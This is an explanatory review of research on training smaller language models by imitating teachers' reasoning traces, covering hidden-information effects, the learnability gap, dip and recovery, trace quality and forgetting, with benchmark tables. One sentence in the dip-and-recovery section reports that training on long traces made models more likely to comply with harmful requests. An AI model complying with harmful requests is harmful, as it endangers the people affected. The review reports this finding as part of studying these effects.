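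In an invented example, each problem requires finding which one of ten candidate primes divides a large number. The teacher works this out without writing anything down, so its trace only names the prime. The student can do long division in writing, but not within the computation for a single token. If each candidate is right equally often, the student's best prediction for that token gives each one a probability of 1/10, for a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. It then names the right prime 10% of the time. If a solution needs two such steps, it succeeds 1% of the time. A student that tested each candidate in writing would always succeed.

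Now suppose that before training, the student tests the candidates on 99% of problems and guesses on the rest. It finds the right prime 99.1% of the time. However, the probability that it names the right prime immediately, as the teacher does, is only 0.1%, so its initial loss is 6.9. Training reduces the loss to 2.3 but also reduces the success rate to 10%. Discarding traces with wrong answers would change nothing, because every trace in the dataset is correct.

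The example shows how copying correct solutions can leave a student worse than before, because the student replaces a method that worked with a conclusion it cannot reach. The example is extreme, since real traces include most of their steps and a student may learn some of the teacher's shortcuts if it sees enough of them.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a general version of this result for teachers that see text hidden from the student. The best student matches the average of the teacher's predictions over all the hidden text the teacher might have seen. Its remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden text, given what the student can read. This is roughly how much the hidden text reveals about the token. The corresponding figure in the divisor example is $\ln 10$. This student's predictions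 are also at least as uncertain as the teacher's are on average.

The problem remains even when the teacher scores the student's own text. *PAST* (2026) gives a proof in which the student must write a string of ten zeros or ten ones. The student writes digits at random, so it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position. A teacher that follows its own advice always succeeds. But the student cannot see the last digit in advance, so the advice it receives is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The student already writes 0 and 1 equally often, so training changes nothing.

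Factual questions pose a similar problem. If a model does not know where a person was born, training it to name the town does not teach it how to work out other people's birthplaces. It can memorize the example, but it also learns to answer such questions by naming a town. Unless some of the examples admit ignorance, the lowest-loss policy is to answer confidently whether or not the model knows. Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Unfamiliar finetuning examples control how language models hallucinate*. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as a reason to choose experts that stay fairly close to the model being trained.

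### Traces written with the answer in view

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hidden information by having the same 7B reasoning model write two sets of solutions, one from the problems alone and one with a full correct solution in its prompt. They trained copies of the model on 800 correct traces from each set. The model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024 before training, 51.0% after training on traces written without the solution, and 20.2% after training on traces written with it. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, the scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%.

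The guided traces resemble the walk of an expert who can see the goal. In a sample of 100 problems, the model's unguided responses averaged about 13,000 tokens and 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When the model could see the full solution, its responses averaged about 1,900 tokens and 9 such words. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 98%, but these responses were much worse training data.

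Hidden information may not be the whole explanation, because the guided traces were also far shorter and expressed less doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) trained models on 800 of their own traces with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. On AIME 2024, a 7B reasoning model fell from 50% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, or from five problems to one. Losing the habit of doubting and checking therefore seems to cause much of the harm, whatever causes the loss. One cause is training on traces written with the answer in view, since a writer who knows the answer has little reason to doubt.

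### How much should the expert know?

A teacher's extra information does not always harm the student. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes a student driving program whose teacher had the exact layout of the scene. The student had only camera images, but it could recover the layout from them. The review suggests that extra information becomes riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

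Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, express the trade-off as a bound. Their method, LEAP, is a version of DAgger in which the expert corrects the student with the help of hidden information. After $N$ rounds, the average performance per step of the best student satisfies

$$\text{student} \ge \text{expert} - u\left(\epsilon + \gamma_N\right)$$

$u$ is again the performance lost from a single wrong step, and $\gamma_N$ is a training error that shrinks with more rounds of training. The realizability gap, $\epsilon$, measures how far the expert's choices are from those of the best policy that uses only the information available to the student. Giving the expert more information improves its performance but can widen this gap, and further rounds do not reduce the gap.

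They tested this on ALFWorld, a text game in which a player must, for example, find a mug, heat it and put it in a cabinet. The expert was given the locations of the objects and the best actions, and was instructed not to reveal them. The student, an 8B Llama model, completed 65.7% of unfamiliar tasks before any corrections. After corrections from an expert that used little of its extra information, it completed 73.1%. This rose to 91% when the expert used a moderate amount, but fell to 5.2% when the expert used too much. A useful expert seems to need enough information to choose a good search, such as checking the likely places for a mug, while still searching as if it had not been given the answer.

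An expert's success at a task is a poor measure of how well it teaches. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared sixteen forms of extra information and found that their effectiveness depended on giving a strong signal aimed at the student's mistakes. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and showed it a worked solution. On problems that an 8B model had failed twelve times in a row, seeing the solution raised the teacher's success rate from 0% to 58.6%. Yet when students answered without an explicit thinking stage, those whose teacher had seen only the problem scored 8.6 points higher than those whose teacher had also seen the solution. With the thinking stage on, the differences were small and mixed.

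Qiu and Agarwal also asked the teachers whether partial solutions were correct so far. Even when they could see the worked solution, teachers of three sizes flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error. They could often reach the right answer from a flawed start, perhaps by following the worked solution, without being able to point out the flaw, which is what an overseer has to do.

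### Imitation compared with learning from a verifier

A student can also learn from a verifier, a program or model that marks answers right or wrong. Setlur and colleagues compare an imitator, which receives only $n$ correct traces from an expert, with a verifier-based learner, which receives only $n$ marked attempts by the base model (the model before this training). They prove that, under four assumptions, the verifier-based learner's advantage can grow as the token budget $H$ increases.

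1. The expert is the best policy within a fixed statistical distance of the base model. Developers can approximate such an expert by sampling the base model and keeping its correct traces.
2. The reward counts speed. Every token after the first correct solution earns 1, so with a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution at token 200 earns about 800 and one at token 900 earns about 100.
3. The expert's solutions to the same problem vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer.
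4. The base model has a reasonable chance of beating its own average reward by a certain margin.

Under these assumptions, there are problems on which every imitator falls short of the expert by order $H/\sqrt{n}$, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most order $H/n$. If $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, these gaps are about 100 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The difference arises because the imitator has to estimate the expert's habits, while the other learner can see directly from the verifier's marks which solutions get more reward. Suppose the expert sometimes solves a problem at token 200 and sometimes at token 900. From 100 traces, the imitator can estimate how often the expert takes the short route to within about five percentage points. The short route gets 700 more reward, so an error of five points can lower the imitator's expected reward by 35.

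The first assumption excludes the teacher in the divisor example, because that teacher does something the student almost never does. The theorem therefore shows a further disadvantage of imitation that appears even when the expert is close to the student. The second assumption is why the imitator's shortfall grows with length. As a fraction of the maximum reward, the shortfall is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ however long the trace is, so the theorem does not show that imitation gets worse with longer solutions when each problem is worth one mark. Setlur and colleagues reply that speed cannot explain the whole gap, because at large budgets the best nearby expert can keep improving only by solving new problems.

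The experiments used Llama models with 3B and 8B parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. The imitators were trained on traces that joined several wrong solutions to a correct one. The alternative sampled many solutions from the base model and used a trained verifier to select the best. It matched imitation with about an eighth of the tokens at test time, or about a sixth of the training data. This suggests that a verifier helps, but it is not a clean comparison of training methods, because only the alternative had a verifier at test time. Imitation did better on problems where the solutions varied little, partly because the verifier made mistakes.

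Verifier-based learning also depends on what the student can already do. Setlur and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the base model's correct solutions beat its average by the required margin. The chance that an attempt is correct and meets this margin is therefore about a quarter of the model's accuracy. The bound on the shortfall is inversely proportional to this chance, so it is fifty times looser for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time than for one that it solves half the time. In the divisor example, marks on final answers would favour testing over guessing as long as the student still sometimes tested candidates. If imitation had removed the tests completely, the verifier could reward only lucky guesses.

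## Experiments on teacher strength, student size and length of training

If a student fails because it cannot carry out the teacher's steps, a large student should learn more from the same traces than a small one. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) tested this on ten students and found that the best kind of trace depends on the student's size. Later experiments complicate this result. Many of these students were worse at mathematics after training than before, and other students that looked damaged recovered when trained for longer.

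### The small-model learnability gap

The ten students were instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained them on teachers' solutions to problems drawn from the 7,500 training problems of MATH. One comparison used two 32B teachers: the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote long traces that revisited earlier steps and changed approach, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which wrote short, direct ones. The other comparison used a 72B and a 3B teacher from the same family. In each comparison, they kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, so the two copies of a student differed only in the traces they were trained on. Each score below is an average over five mathematics benchmarks, which range from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024.

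| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
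| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3B parameters or fewer did better after training on short traces, and every larger student did better after training on long ones. The 1.5B student scored 34.2 after short traces and 27.0 after long ones, while the 32B student scored 59.3 after short traces and 73.0 after long ones. Li and colleagues call this pattern the small-model learnability gap.

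The teacher's size had a smaller effect on the smallest students. Only the three students with 1.5B parameters or fewer did better with the 3B teacher, and by at most 3.5 points. Some of the differences between teachers are too small to interpret. The 3B Qwen student scored 0.3 points higher with the larger teacher, but one more correct answer on AIME 2024 raises a student's average by 0.67 points, because the test has thirty problems and counts for a fifth of the average.

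The gap also depends on the student's earlier training, as well as its parameter count. A 1.5B model that specialised in mathematics showed a much smaller gap than the general 1.5B model, and base models generally showed a larger gap than instruction-trained ones. Li and colleagues conjecture that small students lack the mathematical knowledge needed to follow a strong teacher.

Small students trained on long traces also had trouble ending their answers. In one example, a student repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A small student's answers averaged about 3,400 tokens after training on long traces and 600 after training on short ones. Mixing the two kinds seemed to help. With one long trace for every four short ones, the 3B Qwen student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone, and its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens. A similar mixture of the large and small teachers'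 solutions scored 45.8, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 for the separate sets.

### Adding the untrained student

These tables compare sources of training data but don't show how the students performed before training. As the first section described, Kajitsuka and colleagues added the untrained students to the comparison and found that most of the distilled students performed worse than before training.

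Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for much of the benefit of mixing. The code for the mixed data processed ten times as many examples per parameter update, so it made a tenth as many updates in the same number of passes through the data. When they trained a 7B student on the 72B teacher's traces alone, with the same reduced number of updates, it scored at least as high on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, as it did with the mixture. Runs with fewer updates consistently did less damage. Mixing may therefore have helped mainly because fewer updates changed the student less, but the researchers did not retest the 3B students.

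Comparing teachers makes more sense on tasks where copying them helps. To find such tasks, Kajitsuka and colleagues tested teachers and untrained students on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, with a few worked examples in the prompt. They selected the 15 tasks on which the teachers led by more than 30 percentage points on average. Training reliably improved students on 11 of these tasks in the comparison of teachers of different sizes, and on 10 in the comparison of teachers with traces of different lengths.

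The learnability gap persisted. On 8 of the 11 tasks, the smallest students did better when trained by the smaller teacher. The same pattern appeared for trace length on only 2 of 10 tasks. But when one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's at every student size.

Most of that advantage came from having more correct solutions to copy. In one task, the model must supply the closing brackets that complete a sequence. The 72B teacher solved 90 of the training problems and a 14B teacher solved 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When both sets of students trained only on the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the difference fell to 3.25 points. Li and colleagues' filter removed this advantage by design, which was a reasonable way to isolate the quality of the traces, but a developer choosing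 a teacher would have no reason to discard the stronger one's extra solutions.

Imitation was riskier on tasks where the teachers had a smaller lead over the student. For example, a 7B student answered 82% of object-counting questions correctly before training and between 40% and 56% afterward, depending on the teacher. The test had only about a hundred questions, but the score dropped sharply with all four teachers.

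In a more recent experiment, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) trained three instruction-tuned students with at most 1B parameters. To vary how much the teacher reasoned, it averaged the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in six proportions. Repeating this for three pairs of models gave 54 combinations of teacher and student. In 41 of them, the student did worse on MATH-500 than before this training.

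On average, the untrained students solved 26.9% of the problems, those that copied the short-answer models solved 24.3%, and those that copied the reasoning models solved 13.9%. Small students did better with short traces than with long ones, as in Li and colleagues' tables, but they did best with no training. The students that had copied long traces wrote 4,820 tokens per answer on average, compared with 813 before training, and much of their drop in accuracy came from unfinished answers.

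The students had probably not forgotten how to solve the problems. Kim, Jung and colleagues identified a few directions in the trained weights that were associated with hesitation words and long monologues. Removing these directions from the students that had copied long traces raised the average score from 13.9% to 24.7% and cut the average answer to 1,075 tokens. But for two of the three pairs of teachers, it also returned the students almost to their untrained behaviour, so it may have undone most of the training rather than one harmful habit.

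### Dip and recovery

The students in these experiments trained on a few thousand problems, and Kim, Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they may have stopped training theirs at a bad point. Ren and colleagues tested longer training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs, or passes through the data, on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct long traces from Qwen3-32B. The table shows its scores at four points in training, averaged over three runs. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last column gives the average answer length on LiveCodeBench.

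| Parameter updates | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
| 20 (a quarter of an epoch) | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

After 20 updates, the student was worse than the untrained model at programming, science, instruction-following and even MATH-500. By the end of training, it was better at all of them. Ren and colleagues call this pattern "dip and recovery". In their main results, the GPQA-Diamond score rises from 44.1% for the untrained model, slightly higher than in the table, to 63.3%.

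The student seems to have learned to write long answers before it learned to use the extra length. After 20 updates, its answers were already many times longer than before, but they were seldom better. On a geometry problem, one early checkpoint derived an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. The final model made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, but it tried a second method, found that the results disagreed, and corrected the error.

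A study's findings can therefore depend on when training stops. After one epoch at a low learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters), Ren and colleagues' student scored 40.5% on IFEval and 34.4% on LiveCodeBench, both below the untrained model. Huan and colleagues' student also got worse on these two tests. Ren and colleagues point out that Huan and colleagues' student had trained only briefly, so it might have recovered with more training.

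Ren and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a small set of problems helped more than training once on a larger set. They compared two students trained with the same number of updates and the same number of examples per update. One went through about 2,500 problems eight times and scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 61.7% on AIME 2024. The other went through about 20,000 problems once and scored 46.8% and 48.0% on the same benchmarks.

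A dip also appeared when the traces came from DeepSeek-R1 or dealt with programming instead of mathematics. It was especially deep in Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, which fell from 74.5% to 20.1% on MATH-500 before rising to 92.9%. Granite's IFEval score recovered only partly, falling from 55.2% to 26.5% and then rising to 42.3% by the end of training. InternLM2.5-20B also finished slightly below its starting point on IFEval. The 14B student's scores eventually fell again, even in mathematics, when it was trained for sixteen epochs with a high learning rate that never decreased.

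Smaller students gained less from the same traces. An 8B student improved from 12.0% to 47.7% on AIME 2024 but only from 29.1% to 31.0% on LiveCodeBench. A 1.7B student fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and also scored lower than before training on LiveCodeBench, GPQA-Diamond and IFEval. Its answers to programming problems grew from about 950 tokens to 28,900, close to the limit of 32,768. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early and then wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers. Training did more than lengthen its answers, since it improved on some tests, including from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

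Ren and colleagues compared how well the trained 14B and 1.7B students predicted the teacher's text. The 14B model had its biggest advantage on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a turn in the reasoning. The 1.7B model wrote very long answers but was worse at predicting where the teacher would change course. The analysis covers only eleven long traces, but it fits the endless checking in the number theory example.

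The gains in reasoning came at a cost, since training on long traces also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### What the traces contain

Longer training did not reverse the losses from every dataset. It produced little or no recovery with the NuminaMath solutions, which had lowered most of the 14B student's scores. These human-written solutions covered the same problems as the teacher's traces but were usually short and sometimes skipped steps. The 8B student lost even more than the 14B one, falling from 29.1% to 7.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 54.8% to 37.8% on IFEval.

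Shortness alone cannot explain this. The teacher's final solutions without its thinking were also short, yet the same student scored 31.8% on LiveCodeBench and 63.7% on IFEval after training on them. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality. Missing steps are a plausible cause, because the student has to learn to jump to results it cannot compute in one go. But one set was human-written and the other came from a model in the student's own family, so the experiment does not separate the quality of the solutions from their familiarity to the student.

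Results from the Countdown dataset suggest that students can learn how to search for a solution as well as learn facts. Countdown is a simple game of combining given numbers to reach a target, so its traces contain plenty of trial and error but hardly any mathematical knowledge. After training on them, the 14B student scored 41.7% on AIME 2024, far above its score after training on the teacher's mathematics solutions without the thinking. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but was initially weaker at mathematics, gained less than a point from Countdown. A student may need to know some mathematics before better search helps.

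Traces from equally strong teachers can differ greatly in how well they train students. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct traces for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained four student models on each set of traces and averaged each student's scores across five mathematics benchmarks. All four scored higher when trained on the gpt-oss-120b traces, by about five points for the three Qwen models and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B (50.5% versus 29.5%).

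Yet the students' loss settled much lower on DeepSeek-R1's traces, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per token, compared with about 0.6 on those from gpt-oss. Choosing the teacher whose traces gave the lowest training loss would therefore have meant choosing the worse one. The difference came mostly from routine tokens, such as the digits of an easy sum, which made up more of DeepSeek-R1's text and lowered the average. On words that mark a turn in the reasoning, a trained 8B student had fairly similar losses, about 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss.

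Li, Xi and colleagues could not close the gap by training for up to three times as many steps or by raising the limit on answer length from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens. They then had another model label each step of the traces. About 33% of DeepSeek-R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. A step that proposed an idea was followed directly by another such step 53% of the time in DeepSeek-R1's traces and 34% of the time in gpt-oss's. Students learned the same pattern and sometimes returned to ideas they had already abandoned.

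Two experiments support the view that frequent changes of idea in a teacher's traces harm the student. In the first, Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the steps from every trace. Students of gpt-oss lost accuracy, but students of DeepSeek-R1 lost very little and sometimes improved, so many of the deleted steps had probably contributed nothing. In the second, they ranked DeepSeek-R1's traces by how many steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". An 8B student scored 57.4% after training on all the traces, 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest such steps, and 56.2% after training on the other half. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the score to 54.5%, so length itself was not the problem. Even after training on the better half, the student scored three points below the one trained on gpt-oss's traces, so frequent changes of idea explain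 only part of the difference.

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison between 10,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces that contained abandoned attempts and 10,000 that did not. Three students generally scored higher and wrote shorter answers after training on the traces without abandoned attempts, including on science questions outside the training subject. The sets may also have differed in difficulty, because a teacher probably abandons more attempts on hard problems.

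As a remedy, Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to rewrite traces for a particular student. They rewarded it only when the rewritten trace contained no abandoned attempt, and rewarded it more when the student could easily predict the text. They report that students learned more from the rewritten traces than from the originals. Some signs of doubt may still be worth keeping, because accuracy fell sharply when researchers suppressed expressions of uncertainty in a model's own traces, as the previous section described. The harm seems to come from moving between ideas without working any of them out, while checking remains useful.

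### Training on another model's chat answers

The experiments described so far used mathematics problems or games, so the student had to learn a method and a writing style at the same time. In May 2026, researchers trained students on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat prompts, and then tested them on mathematics. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Each test had 200 questions.

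Scores on IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, mostly held up. On MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, some students did much worse, with larger losses on harder problems. MMLU requires only a one-token answer, so the damage appeared mainly where the student had to reason at length. Removing the few simple mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference. The loss varied a great deal with the student and teacher, but Qwen students got worse even when they copied Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger models.

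The researchers tested four explanations.

1. **The student imitates a weaker teacher.** Losses did tend to be larger when the teacher was weaker. But the trend predicted a substantial loss even for a teacher equal to the student, and the stronger teachers caused losses too. Much of the correlation also came from two Llama models, and without them it fell to 0.39.

2. **Surprising text pushes the parameters in harmful directions.** How improbable the student found the teacher's answers was only weakly related to the loss. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were even more surprising than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less damage.

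3. **Training adds noise to the parameters.** Noise should harm the student in every context. The researchers mixed the teacher's answers with the student's own and labelled them as two different modes in the prompt. With LoRA, the student got worse only in the teacher's mode. When they trained all the parameters, two Qwen students still showed this separation, but a 70B Llama student got worse in both modes.

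4. **The student adopts a style of reasoning that it uses badly.** By style, the researchers mean habits such as how a model divides up a problem, checks its work and sets out its steps. They favour this explanation, and the strongest evidence for it is that the loss was easy to reverse. A small amount of training on chat answers that the student had written before it met the teacher usually restored most of its mathematics score. These answers had nothing to do with the test problems, so they could hardly have taught the mathematics again.

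Other tests fit the fourth explanation. Starting an answer with a passage from the untrained Qwen model helped the damaged Qwen student more than it helped Llama models, so the passage did more than give away part of the solution. Some Qwen3 models can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage. They lost less performance when they trained on the teacher's answers without this stage and used it again in the test. The researchers also put examples of the teacher's writing in the prompt during training and removed them afterwards, so that the student would link the style to the prompt. This worked for some students but not others.

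Students trained on their own answers, rewritten in a pirate's voice, lost little except on IFEval. The rewriting changed the voice but kept the student's own way of solving problems, so "style" must mean more than an unusual voice.

The students in the reversal test had copied Llama-3.1-8B, a weak teacher, so the test does not show that damage from a stronger teacher is equally easy to undo. Sampling up to 64 answers per problem narrowed the gap between the damaged student and the untrained one but did not close it, and reinforcement learning did not reliably close it either. Some of the loss may therefore involve more than style.

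### Capacity, unfinished training and style

Limited capacity is the most natural explanation for the differences between large and small students. It also explains why eight epochs were enough for a 14B student but not for a 1.7B one. However, it does not explain why training on chat answers made much larger models worse at mathematics, since those answers contained almost no mathematics that could have been too hard for them. A student that merely lacked the capacity to learn from a teacher might also have kept its old abilities. Explaining their loss requires the further assumption that training replaces methods that worked, which misspecification allows.

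Unfinished training explains Ren and colleagues' results well, but the other results less easily. Students of DeepSeek-R1 stayed behind students of gpt-oss however long they trained. Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that fewer updates did less damage, which is consistent with the advice to train for longer if performance dips and then recovers. A very short run stops before the student has changed much, a longer one stops during the dip, and a much longer one continues until performance recovers.

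Li, Yue and colleagues' students trained on about 11,000 long traces, counting repeats, while Ren and colleagues' trained on about 164,000. But the 14B student had already recovered on MATH-500 after about 10,000 traces, so the number of traces alone doesn't explain the conflict. Another difference is that Ren and colleagues started with base models, while Li, Yue and colleagues' students had already learned to work through problems during instruction training. Those students therefore had less to gain from the long traces and more to lose.

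An unfamiliar style best explains losses on subjects that the training data did not cover and losses that a little training can reverse. But unfamiliarity does not always make a teacher worse. gpt-oss was harder for students to predict than DeepSeek-R1, but they still learned more from it. Ren and colleagues' 14B student also adopted a new way of reasoning and eventually did far better with it than with its old one.

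The three explanations may describe parts of one process, in which training quickly replaces the student's habits with the teacher's. The student uses the new habits badly at first, and its capacity and prior knowledge help determine whether it ever uses them well. The surge in output length before accuracy recovers and the small students that never stop checking both fit this account.

The account also implies that a little training on its own old answers should help a student that is still in the dip but harm one that has recovered, because it would remove a style the student has learned to use. None of these experiments tested this. Testing it on Ren and colleagues' early and late checkpoints, and on a small student that never recovered, would help distinguish a lost habit from a missing ability.

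## Experiments comparing a model's own solutions with a teacher's

If a student model gets worse because it copies reasoning habits it can't use well, training on its own solutions should harm it less. Experiments mostly support this, but only when those solutions resemble what the student would write now. Training on a fixed set of its older solutions can do as much damage as training on a teacher's. When the teacher and student were trained from the same base model, imitating the teacher works about as well as training on solutions the student has just generated.

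### Rejection sampling and STaR

Rejection sampling trains a student on its own attempts after filtering out those with wrong answers. STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) repeats the cycle of sampling, filtering and training, so that each new version of the student writes the next set of solutions. According to *Beyond the Answer* (2026), when the first attempts at a problem fail, the model sees the correct answer and writes a rationale for it. This yields data on problems the student cannot solve. But the model writes these rationales with the answer in view, and in an experiment by Kim, Luo and colleagues, a student lost more than thirty points on AIME after training on traces written with a full solution in view.

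The filter checks only final answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time, and when it does, the student trains on whatever reasoning came before it.

Reinforcement learning has largely replaced these repeated rounds. It samples new attempts throughout training instead of once per round, and it also learns from failed attempts. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, regard STaR as approximately on-policy reinforcement learning. Developers still use rejection sampling as a low-compute first stage of training, and they apply the same filter to teachers' traces.

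### Scores on the trained subject

In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen2.5 base models on problems from MATH. One copy of each model learned from 8,955 correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family. Another copy learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Neither copy trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

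| Student | MATH-500 before | After teacher's solutions | After own attempts | GSM8K before | After teacher's solutions | After own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 22.6 | 24.0 | 27.2 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 31.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.0 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 46.0 | 58.8 |
| 3B | 58.8 | 53.0 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 64.6 |

Copying the teacher lowered the two larger students' MATH-500 scores and reduced the 1.5B student's score on GSM8K, the easier test, by almost thirteen points. Learning from their own attempts raised all three students' MATH-500 scores by about five or six points and hardly changed their GSM8K scores. Huang and colleagues suspect that an expert may take leaps of reasoning that a small student cannot follow. However, they did little tuning of the training settings, and the two copies of each student differed in training method as well as in who wrote the solutions.

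*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned markedly more from reasoning traces they had generated themselves than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The proposed reason is that a stronger model works at a different level of abstraction, with different notation and larger or smaller steps, so the student has to adapt to an unfamiliar style and improve its ability at the same time.

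### Loss of other abilities

Chen and colleagues studied what student models forget during training. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: following instructions, answering MMLU knowledge questions, or playing the arithmetic game Countdown. Each task had between 10,000 and 13,000 training problems. They measured the average change in performance across the other tasks, MATH, and two safety tests.

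Some student models trained on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Others trained on their own correct answers, taken from five attempts per problem made before training began. A third group trained with reinforcement learning. The two smallest models lost the following average number of points on the other tasks:

| Student | Trained task | Teacher's answers | Own earlier answers | Reinforcement learning |
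|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Training a student on its own answers did less damage than training it on the teacher's in three of the six cases and slightly more in the other three, so using the student's own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on other tasks by less than two points in every case. An 8B Llama model trained on the teacher's answers gained 25.5 points on Countdown and lost 36.4 on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points on Countdown without losing any on the other tasks, so learning less doesn't explain why it forgot less.

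Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways, and Chen and colleagues tested them separately. Removing the penalty for drifting away from the starting model changed little, except for Llama models on the instruction task. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which lacked the group-based weighting of attempts, learned less but still forgot far less than models trained with SFT. The remaining difference they considered was the freshness of the data. To test it, they went back to plain SFT on the student's correct answers, but had the student write new ones at the start of each pass. Two Qwen students trained this way matched or exceeded the accuracy achieved by training on the teacher's answers, with little or no forgetting.

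A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in students that trained on their own old answers. But those students never reached the same score on the trained task, even with five times as many passes.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a single explanation for these differences. They claim that a model forgets in proportion to how far training moves its output on the new task, whatever the training method. (The relation they fitted is a curve, so "in proportion" is loose.) They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model before training, $\pi_0$, and the model after it, $\pi$:

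$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task. It is zero if the two models give every output the same probability. A developer can compute it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

Why would a student's own solutions keep this distance small? Suppose that a student factors a quadratic equation correctly in 40% of its attempts, uses the formula correctly in 9%, completes the square correctly in 1%, and gets the other half wrong. Rejection sampling removes the wrong half and leaves the three methods in their old ratio, at 80%, 18% and 2%. If $q$ is this new mixture and $p$ is the student's original success rate, the distance is

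$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\ln p = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

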